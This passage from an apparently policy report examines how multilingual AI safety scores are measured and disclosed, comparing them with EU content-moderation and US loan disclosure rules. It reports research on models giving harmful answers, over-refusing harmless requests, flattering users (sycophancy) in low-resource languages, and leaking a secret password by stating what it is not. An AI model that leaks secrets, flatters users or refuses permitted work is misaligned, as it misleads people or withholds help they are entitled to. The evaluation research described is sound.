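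Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly reflects English answers to Telugu questions. Neither model often replied entirely in Cantonese. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless were irrelevant to the question. The Telugu graders remark that a model nobody has tested properly in Telugu should reply that it doesn't understand.

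### What a faulty judge does to a score

The institutes had people check about 700 answers per model in each language. A developer reporting on dozens of languages with every release would probably rely on an automated judge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, reports that results from the exercise's automated judge looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them and found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

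The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in each of the other four languages. These percentages probably overstate how much the disagreement would distort a safety score, because they seem to include disputes over whether an answer counted as a refusal. The French graders, for example, agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

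Japan's team published enough detail to show the effect on a score. Of one model's 400 answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. Of the other model's 400 answers, people found 30 unacceptable and the judge caught 11. The judge never condemned an answer that people had accepted. A developer using this judge alone would have reported failure rates of 10% and 3% when the human graders' figures were 20% and 7.5%. (The graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them readier to agree when it condemned an answer.)

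The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. It also made more obvious mistakes. In one French test, the model declined to reveal the secret password "Delta012" but then told the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as safe.

Judges in other languages can err in the opposite direction. The Kiswahili team found safe answers that the judge had marked as unsafe. Two numbers describe both kinds of error: *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *specificity*, the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. The reported rate is then

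observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. In English, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 1,000 answers, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flags about 10 of the 950 safe ones, so the developer reports an unsafe rate of about 5.5%. In Telugu, the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 92%. It correctly flags 30 of the 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 76 safe ones, so the developer reports 10.6%. The model appears about twice as unsafe in Telugu only because the judge is less accurate in that language.

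With these error rates, which are invented for illustration, a model that never gave an unsafe answer in Telugu would still have a reported unsafe rate of 8%. If the developer cut the true rate from 5% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 10.6% to 9.0%, about half the real improvement. Craswell's dynamic disclosure depends on buyers noticing such improvements, so these measurement errors would weaken it.

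If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them by turning the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the Telugu example this gives (0.106 − 0.08) / 0.52, which is the correct rate of 5%. But a small error in the judge's specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were really 94% rather than 92%, the same observed rate would mean a true rate of 8.5%. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because unsafe answers are rare. At a true rate of 5%, native speakers would have to grade 1,000 answers to find 50 unsafe ones, and with only 50, an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

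The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate an automated judge separately in each language and cultural context. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 language tests, 27 of them about safety, and shows why this is needed. It cites results for WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text and whose makers tested it only in English. On a scale where 100% means it finds all harmful text and raises no false alarms, WildGuard scored 79% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2% on Tamil.

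Human graders are the best available check, but they are imperfect. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their own verdict on a second look. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one grader. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth came from the graders.

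### How many prompts a score needs

Even if the judge made no mistakes, chance would still affect the results. If a model fails on 5 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is roughly 2% to 11%.

Comparing two languages takes many more prompts. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each language is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

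where the constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 5% from 8%, a tester needs about 1,050 prompts in each language. The institutes had at most 699, and no more than 251 for any one kind of harm. Asking the same questions in both languages helps a little, since it removes the luck of getting harder questions in one of them.

Judge errors and sampling errors also compound. With the imaginary Telugu judge, two models with true rates of 5% and 8% would appear to have rates of 10.6% and 12.2%, and it would take about 6,500 prompts per model to tell them apart. Writing that many good Telugu prompts and finding people to check the judge is much harder than generating the answers, which costs little.

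In Anthropic's April 2026 table, Claude Mythos Preview's best and worst languages were about half a percentage point apart. By the same formula, reliably distinguishing 2.0% from 2.5% would take nearly 14,000 prompts per language, and the table has no error bars to show whether the difference is real.

### Why some models do worse in English

A raw failure rate also combines several possible causes. A high rate in Thai might mean that the model is unsafe in every language, that it is weak in Thai, or that a few of the Thai prompts are badly translated. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. They treated language models as the pupils and safe responses as correct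 answers.

They tested 61 configurations of models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model run at a particular setting of randomness, and the 61 came from 16 underlying models. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times over, which made 1.9 million answers. Their equation for the probability of a safe answer is

*P*(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

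where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and

- *θ* is the model's general robustness;
- *δ* is how much more or less robust that model is in the language in question;
- *β* is the difficulty of the prompt in English;
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language for all models;
- *τ* is the gap for one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else;
- *α* is how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

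In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. If a prompt has *α* = 1 and a model's robustness exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. If Thai adds 0.5 to the difficulty for the language as a whole and another 1 for this particular prompt, the chance falls to 62%.

The estimates are possible because every model answers every prompt in every language. When most models fail on one Thai prompt but not on its English version or on other Thai prompts, that prompt gets a large *τ*. When one model does worse than the rest across all the Thai prompts, that model gets a negative *δ*. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their gaps were close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small unless the data showed otherwise. They acknowledge that they chose the 40 by a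 rule of thumb.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models mostly showed the older pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers often in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, and allowing for these changed the rates by less than one point. People wrote the prompts in English, so translation may also have weakened them. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the reversal appeared again on XSafety, the test set from Wang's team, but XSafety is also translated. Better evidence is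 that the GPT models answered the same translated prompts without showing the reversal. That suggests that the developers trained their models differently, for example by accepting more risk in English for the sake of helpfulness, though nobody has found the mechanism.

The count of 22 includes the same models more than once, at different randomness settings. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was also only about 3%, so its gap between languages can't be very large. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. Whether a particular model is "worse in English" can therefore depend on the test. A reporting rule should at least require the English figure alongside the others, since for some models it will be the worst.

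The study also gives a reason not to test each prompt only once, as the institutes did for their published scores. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Zhang and colleagues found more of these borderline prompts in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in the languages that already have the least data.

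The researchers' check on the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, has a similar weakness. Two of the researchers graded 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% to 97% of them, which is reassuring overall. But they graded only 30 answers per language, too few to establish how well the judge works in a language such as Javanese, and they relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

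### Translated prompts and local ones

Nearly all of this testing uses prompts translated from English. Translation is cheap and makes the languages comparable, because every model gets the same questions, at least in principle. But in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one language, and a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about stealing it. A harmless answer about warming up a car may then count as a failure. When native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, they found notable problems in 11%.

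Errors can also make a model look safer than it is. In the institutes' Malay prompts, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. French graders saw a model misread a coded question and answer a different one, and that answer passed as acceptable.

Bad translation seems to explain a few extreme results but not the general pattern. Across all prompts, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found that 12 had lost cultural meaning. For example, an American racial slur means little to a Thai reader. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat this loss of meaning as a plausible but unproven cause.

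Language models now do much of the translating for safety tests, and they sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first, and repeated attempts fixed all but four. Dropping the failed items could have made the test easier, since a translation model is most likely to refuse the most harmful requests. Automatic checks also missed items that were still in English, about 1.2% of those audited. If such items remain in a Hindi test, its score partly measures safety in English.

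Tests written by local people can find dangers that translated tests miss. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian test that covers regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy, neither of which appears in the standard lists of harms. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or in Javanese. Yet 18 of the 27 safety tests in the review use only the standard written form of a language. The institutes' Farsi prompts were also formal, though people chat in an informal Farsi that differs substantially from the formal language.

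Having local writers compose the questions makes scores hard to compare across languages. If Indonesian writers produce harder questions than Polish writers do, a model that is equally safe in both languages will score worse in Indonesian. ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53% of the time on a Chinese test called FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two earlier Chinese tests. Mustafa and Wu attribute the gap to FLAMES's grounding in Chinese values, but FLAMES also uses trickier prompts, and the figures don't separate the two effects. Similarly, the locally grounded questions in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) can't distinguish the effect of a language from the effect of a country.

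Using both kinds of test seems better than using either alone. Developers could use a shared translated set to compare languages and a smaller local set to look for problems that the shared one misses. They could report the two results separately, since an average would be hard to interpret. Good translation is possible but takes work. One project in Mustafa and Wu's review cut errors in its Bengali prompts from 71% to 12% by having a model adapt the text and people refine it.

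### Harms that refusal tests miss

A model can pass every test of harmful requests and still mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A user who asks a model to confirm a dangerous belief may not be asking for anything it would normally refuse. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models in 38 languages. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prewritten replies, one that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or declined, averaged over the pieces of text in each reply.

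In five languages that are nearly absent from standard instruction-following training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, every model favoured the agreeable reply more often than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Sarvam-M showed no such increase in the study's low-resource group, which includes languages such as Hindi and Tamil. The increase was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on subjects such as illegal activities and drug use.

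These numbers are not ready for a public safety table. The models chose between prepared replies instead of writing their own, and a model that barely understands Lao may prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to agreement, such as more familiar wording. The result is still a reason to doubt that an unsafe response rate covers everything people mean by safety. The Farsi team saw a real instance when a model was presented with the view that girls should not get an education. It condemned the view strongly in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi, and both answers counted as acceptable.

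Over-refusal is easier to measure, but only five of the 27 safety tests in Mustafa and Wu's review measure it systematically. Al Sahili and colleagues found that, outside English, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages.

### Figures that developers could publish now

For widely spoken languages such as Hindi, Japanese or Arabic, developers could already publish an unsafe response rate and an over-refusal rate, each based on at least 1,000 prompts and given with its 95% interval. Alongside these rates, they should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that language, based on answers that at least two native speakers graded without seeing the judge's verdict. They should also report the share of answers that were unintelligible, off topic or in the wrong language, because the treatment of unclear answers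 changed GPT-4's score in Hmong so much.

Where no automated judge is reliable, people can grade all the answers in a smaller sample. With 300 answers, a failure rate of 5% has a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. That is too wide to rank two good models, but a sample of this size would easily reveal a gap as large as ChatGPT's in Bengali in 2023. For such languages, publishing a broad band, such as "under 10%" or "over 20%", would be more honest than publishing a figure with two decimal places. Separate results for each kind of harm would each need a sample of this size.

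Ranking developers is not yet defensible unless they are all tested with the same prompts, judge and product version, and even then small differences mean little. It is easier to measure changes within one model line in one language, because if the judge makes the same mistakes each year, they partly cancel out. However, if a new model opens more of its answers with warnings, the judge could wrongly mark more of them as safe, and the model would appear to have improved. Test prompts also leak into training data, and the Forum considers such leaks harder to detect in translated tests, so developers will have to replace the prompts from time to time. When they do, they should also run the previous model on the new prompts, as Anthropic did for its April table.

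## Content moderation reports by language under the EU Digital Services Act

The closest existing reporting rule applies to social media rather than AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal and harmful material. Since 2023 it has required the largest platforms to publish figures, for each of the EU's official languages, on content moderation, which means finding such material and removing or restricting it. Like the rule proposed for AI, this requirement sets no minimum, so a platform with no Latvian-speaking moderators complies by reporting zero.

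### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the Act requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including how accurate their automated systems are. Article 42 requires "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months. These platforms must give the number of people who moderate the EU service, broken down by official language, and describe their qualifications, linguistic expertise and training, as quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). Article 42 also requires them to report the accuracy of their automated systems for each official language.

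The Act doesn't explain how to count moderators or what "accuracy" means. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) is about how to interpret the second term. Early reports differed in format, categories and the months they covered. The European Commission later acknowledged in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* that this had made them harder to compare.

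To remedy the lack of a common reporting method, the Commission adopted standard templates in November 2024 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Platforms had to collect data in the new form from 1 July 2025, and they published the first harmonised reports in February 2026, more than two years after they began reporting.

### Moderators in German, Dutch and Latvian

The table shows how many moderators three companies listed for a large, a medium-sized and a small EU language. The 2023 figures for X, formerly Twitter, come from DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) and the Daily Dot. X's autumn 2024 figures come from its *DSA Transparency Report*. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a Danish government body, compiled the spring 2024 figures in *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024). The rest come from *Overview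 of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate. Meta counts its Facebook and Instagram moderators together.

| Company and report | German | Dutch | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, autumn 2023 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| X, spring 2024 | 61 | 1 | 0 |
| X, autumn 2024 (primary language) | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok, spring 2024 | 837 | 162 | 10 |
| TikTok, second half of 2024 | 532 | 99 | 22 |
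| Meta, spring 2024 | 223 | 52 | 2 |
| Meta, second half of 2024 | 470 | 154 | 4 |

X had the worst figures and the worst press, yet it cut its moderation team further, from 2,294 people to 1,275 in a year. Dutch media had reported that X had only one Dutch-speaking moderator. By autumn 2024 it had none, although it counted 5.1 million logged-in users in the Netherlands. A company representative told Euronews (2024) that automated tools were more effective than human moderators, which may be true but can't be checked using staff numbers.

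TikTok's moderator counts fell by more than a third for German and Dutch, more than doubled for Latvian, and roughly doubled for Estonian and Lithuanian, to 17 and 19. This shift could be a response to criticism over small languages, but relabelling probably explains part of the fall in the large ones. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had fewer English, French and German moderators and more staff with no assigned language, while the total rose slightly, from 6,287 to 6,354. YouTube's English count fell from 17,507 to 4,187 over the same two reporting periods as TikTok's in the table, and its later report lists 5,747 "agnostic" reviewers, who mostly handle material that requires no language skills.

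Meta's counts of reviewers doubled or tripled in most languages, which looks more like a change in counting than new hiring. Spanish went from 147 to 3,110 and Portuguese from 45 to 2,088, and INACH explains that these include people who review posts from outside the EU. Danish had the third-fastest growth, from 6 to 39, after the Danish centre pointed out in June 2024 that Meta neglected Danish compared with Swedish and Finnish. This is the best evidence in the figures that publicity worked, but it is only weak evidence, because Slovak also quadrupled even though the Danish centre had not singled it out.

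According to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, Meta's latest report lists roughly 5,900 EU moderators, down from about 7,700 in March 2026, as the company moves the work to AI. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that automated systems already carried out 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. The number of moderators for a language therefore describes a shrinking part of how Facebook moderates in that language.

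### How platforms measured accuracy

The duty to report accuracy by language should have covered automated moderation. In 2024, X measured its error rate by how often users appealed its decisions and how often it then reversed them. Users appealed 5.8% of automated removals for violent speech in German, 4.8% in English, 0.6% in Polish and none in Latvian. The appeal rate was above 4.5% in all five languages for which X listed at least five moderators, and no higher than 2.5% in any other language.

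These rates don't reliably measure errors. They are lowest in the languages in which X employed almost nobody, more likely because people appeal less in those languages or the systems remove only the most blatant posts there than because the systems work best there. Appeals also don't cover harmful posts that X left up. Some of the rates aren't shares, since one language has an appeal rate of 1,304.6% for suspensions over intellectual property, or about thirteen appeals per suspension.

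The new templates ask for three standard measures instead. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all posts that it handled correctly. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first harmonised reports from eight platforms. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%.

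If bad posts are rare, a system can miss nearly half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A system with Facebook's recall catches 520 of them and misses 480. At 96% precision, it also removes about 22 innocent posts. That makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%. When bad posts are this rare, almost any system would score well on accuracy in any language.

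YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means YouTube's systems catch one or two of every thousand rule-breaking items. Since YouTube removes millions of items on its own initiative, Google has probably calculated something other than what the template is meant to collect.

Reporting by language was worse still. Only Facebook and Instagram gave the three measures for all 24 official languages. LinkedIn gave them for 22 and X for seven, though Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere describe LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country, so it may not belong in this group. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which doesn't separate the languages in Belgium, where people post in Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Pinterest left out the breakdown.

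X had published appeal rates for removals in 21 languages in 2024, so the better measure covered two thirds fewer languages. One plausible reason is that counting appeals is free, but to estimate recall a company must pay people to grade a sample of posts in each language, including posts that the system left alone.

These reports don't show whether moderation became more accurate between 2023 and 2026. X's appeal rates and its later precision and recall figures measure different things, and the harmonised series has only two reports.

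### Who used the figures

Journalists quickly reported the headcounts, usually for their own readers' language. DutchNews reported the single Dutch speaker, the Daily Dot compared X's one Polish moderator with its 14 million users in Poland, and Kroet noted that TikTok had nobody for Maltese or Irish. The Danish centre asked for a legal minimum that would require moderators to cover every official language sufficiently. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worried that disclosure would replace such standards. In this case, disclosure gave a public body evidence to support its request for one, though the EU has not adopted the idea.

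*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the moderator counts with the amount users post in each language and reports large disparities. According to The Media Leader's summary, *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, 16 million EU users of X, or 14% of the total, had no moderators for their national language, as did 8 million users of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat. The trade publication presents this as a problem for advertisers, who can pressure a platform more than most users can.

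*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses the staffing counts in Twitter's first report to estimate how much hate speech its moderators could review. If 31% of moderation work concerns hate speech, as the paper assumes, they could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. These are estimates from a model, not observations of what moderators did, but nobody outside the company could have made them without the published counts.

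The clearest official use of these reports came in May 2024, when the Commission demanded internal documents from X. *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* cites X's own report, which showed that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over moderation, so the report supported an existing case.

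A regulator had asked questions because of a published number, but a penalty that resulted from one is harder to find. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, against X, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), which attacks the law as censorship. The fine concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the languages its moderators speak.

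### Reliable zeros and unreliable rankings

Supporters of the rule can point out that it exposed neglect that companies had no reason to reveal. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposes similar reports from AI developers, uses X's figures as an example of what the Act made visible. X reported at most two moderators for languages such as Dutch, Italian and Polish, and more than 2,000 for English.

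Critics can reply that the counts aren't comparable. YouTube counts anyone who reviewed at least ten videos in six months, while other platforms count everyone who speaks the language, whether or not they use it at work. A trilingual moderator may appear three times. X's autumn 2024 report lists 69 people with German as their primary language and 71 with it as a secondary one. X says the two lists overlap, so it could have anywhere from 71 to 140 German speakers. Trujillo and colleagues found that even in the harmonised reports, X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators.

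Platforms also don't have to publish how much users post in each language or how much of it needs a human decision, which makes the moderator counts hard to compare. The Danish centre calculated that TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for every 52,000 users in Denmark and Facebook one for every 733,000, but without those figures readers can't tell whether Danes were worse off on Facebook. *Trading nuance for scale?* identifies a similar gap in the Act's public database of moderation decisions, where platforms don't have to record the language of the content they removed.

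Both sides are partly right, because the figures are good evidence that a platform has no moderators for a language but poor evidence of how platforms compare. TikTok listed 532 German speakers and Meta 470, but the counting problems make it unsafe to conclude that TikTok moderates German better. LinkedIn and X listed no Danish speakers in spring 2024, and a different counting method would not have produced any. Even a zero doesn't measure harm, since Pinterest, where users mostly share pictures, may manage without a Finnish speaker more easily than X.

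Public exposure did not reliably lead platforms to improve coverage of neglected languages, though. X is the clearest example, as it covered fewer languages after the bad publicity than before. The rule may have prevented deeper cuts, but there is no comparison group to test this because it took effect for all the largest platforms at around the same time.

### Languages outside the rule

The Act requires reporting by language only for the EU's official languages. These include Maltese but not Luxembourgish, the most common first language in Luxembourg, or Russian, which a large minority in Latvia speaks at home. Basque, Turkish, Arabic, Ukrainian and Catalan are also excluded, although Catalan has several times as many speakers as Estonian, which is covered. X voluntarily included Hebrew in its first report, but its autumn 2024 tables cover only official EU languages.

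The law still partly covers these languages. A College of Europe brief on relations between Europe and the Arab world points out that very large platforms must also assess how risks vary with context, including linguistic differences. But a platform can meet that duty with a written description, without giving a figure for Arabic that people could compare from year to year.

### What carries over to model safety

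The headcount is not a precedent for publishing safety results, because it is an input. Sixty-nine German-speaking moderators make users safer only if they review the right posts and decide well. The equivalent for an AI developer would be the number of Hausa speakers it pays to attack its model, or the number of Hausa examples in its safety training. The Llama 2 experiments showed that such an input can achieve little. Inputs are easier to check, though, because an auditor can look at a payroll, while the rate of unsafe responses depends on a sample of prompts and a judge that may be wrong.

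Safety scores measure outcomes, which can differ between languages in ways that staffing would not predict. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often Microsoft's chatbot Copilot blocked questions about elections, a safeguard Microsoft had added. Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the EU elections in English, 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. It blocked 96% of questions about the US elections in English but only 20% in German, even though every large platform employs moderators for German. The researchers got these results by typing questions into Copilot. Measuring Facebook's recall would be harder for outsiders, because they would first have to find the posts it missed.

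The accuracy figures are a closer parallel, and they show how much a rate depends on its denominator. If developers could report the share of all conversations that end safely, every language would score close to 100%, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime. The unsafe response rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from harmful requests. Snapchat's difficulty doesn't arise in a test, where the developer chooses the language of each prompt, but it would if a law required rates from real use, since people mix languages in a single message.

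The EU's experience also supports settling the template before the duty begins and checking files automatically before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. In the first harmonised reports, TikTok entered country codes instead of language codes for seven languages, a mistake that simple software would have caught. Very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year, but an audit after publication cannot stop a faulty file from going out.

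Zeros were the most dependable part of the DSA tables, so a reporting rule for AI could require developers to include an entry for every listed language, even if the entry is "not tested". Under a voluntary system, developers can leave out the languages they didn't test. A "not tested" entry doesn't require a judge to score the model's responses, and readers can compare it across developers.

The DSA figures also had an audience that safety scores might lack. Each of the 24 official languages is backed by a national government, and nearly all have a press that covers large technology companies. A Dutch newspaper noticed the figure for Dutch, and an agency of a Danish ministry noticed the figure for Danish. A bad safety score in Kamba, a Kenyan language, would need someone with a similar interest to complain about it.

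## Loan and credit card disclosures

Borrowers have more reason than most people to read a disclosure, since it states what they will owe. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made lenders calculate and state the cost of credit in a uniform way, best known through the annual percentage rate (APR). Payday lenders, which make small loans due on the borrower's next payday, typically charge $15 to $17 for every $100. A charge of $17 for two weeks is an APR of 17% × 365/14, or 443%. A credit card might have an APR of 16%, and someone who saw only the $17 fee could easily think the card and the payday loan cost about the same.

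Economists have measured how well borrowers understand loan disclosures and what they do after reading them. If people ignore these disclosures when their own money is at stake, hardly anyone will read a table of safety scores before using a chatbot.

### What mortgage borrowers understood

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested mortgage forms for the US Federal Trade Commission. They gave 819 recent mortgage borrowers the paperwork for two imaginary loans and asked up to 25 questions about it. Half saw the forms that lenders used at the time, and half saw a three-page form that Lacko and Pappalardo had designed from scratch, with every key cost on the first page. People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the new one.

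| Question | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of the two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Whether there was a large final payment | 30% | 30% |
| The APR | 20% | 5% |
| Why the APR and the interest rate can differ | 79% | 59% |

Four in five people could find the APR on the existing forms, but about as many could not say why it might differ from the interest rate. Similarly, anyone could find the Hindi figure in a safety table, but some readers probably would not know what the developer counted as harmful. The question closest to a real choice was which loan cost less. Even with the new form, a quarter of people got it wrong, and guessing would get about half the answers right.

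Customers of subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit, did almost as well on the existing forms as customers of ordinary lenders, answering 59.6% of questions correctly compared with 62.0%. That suggests the wrong answers had more to do with the forms than with the readers. A regulator could test a draft safety table the same way, by giving corporate buyers the results for two models and asking which is safer in Hindi.

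But everyone in the experiment had to read the forms, and nobody was borrowing. In separate interviews with 36 recent borrowers, Lacko and Pappalardo found people whose mortgages cost much more than they believed, and some seemed to learn this during the interview. Others had relied on a loan officer or broker to explain the terms. In *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) also cite the FTC's own cases to show that the required forms had not stopped lenders from deceiving customers.

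### Messages on payday loan envelopes

One well-chosen message can change how much people borrow, at least for a few months. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with 77 stores of a large US payday loan chain, where staff handed customers their cash in specially printed envelopes. The researchers randomised which envelope each store used each day, and some customers got the company's plain envelope. Staff asked customers to let the researchers see their later loans, and 1,441 people, about a fifth of those asked, agreed.

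One message compared the 443% APR of a payday loan with the 16% APR of a credit card. Another gave the dollar cost of owing $300 for three months, which was $270 in payday fees or $15 on a credit card. A third showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

Over roughly the next four months, customers with the plain envelope borrowed in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar message lowered that by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also cut the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235, while the APR message cut it by $38 and the renewal message by $28. Only the dollar message reliably affected whether people borrowed, though the differences between the messages could be due to chance.

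All of these customers had already signed a form that stated the APR. When Bertrand and Morse later reached 185 of them by phone, about half said they did not know the APR on a typical payday loan. Many of the rest gave a figure close to 17%, apparently mistaking the fee for the annual rate. The dollar message worked without requiring customers to know what an annual rate is, and it added up the fees over several renewals. Customers also received it with their cash, shortly before they had to decide whether to renew.

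Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that information most helps the people best equipped to use it. But in this experiment, borrowers without a college education responded more strongly than other borrowers, perhaps because the message already included the calculations. So a disclosure can reach less educated readers if it is designed for the decision they face.

Customers who received the dollar message still borrowed in about 48% of pay periods. The experiment also held the lender's behaviour fixed. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), an otherwise enthusiastic post on the blog Credit Slips, describes this as a serious limit on how far the result generalises. A lender required to hand out such envelopes permanently might change its fees or its sales pitch. In Craswell's terms, Bertrand and Morse tested a static disclosure, so their results can't show whether lenders would respond by offering better loans,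 as some food producers responded to labels by improving their products.

### A repayment notice and a limit on fees

In the CARD Act of 2009, the US Congress tried both direct regulation and disclosure on the same credit card customers. The Act let banks charge for exceeding a credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance, and the usual late fee fell from about $40 to $25. The Act also required monthly statements to show the cost of paying only the minimum each month and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years.

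Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured the effects using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They compared consumer cards, which the Act covered, with small-business cards, which it did not:

effect = (consumer cards after − consumer cards before) − (business cards after − business cards before)

Subtracting the change in business cards removes anything that affected both kinds of card, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The method works only if the two kinds would have moved in parallel without the Act, as they had before it.

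The fee limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, or $11.9 billion on the $744 billion that Americans then owed on credit cards. Customers with low credit scores gained the most.

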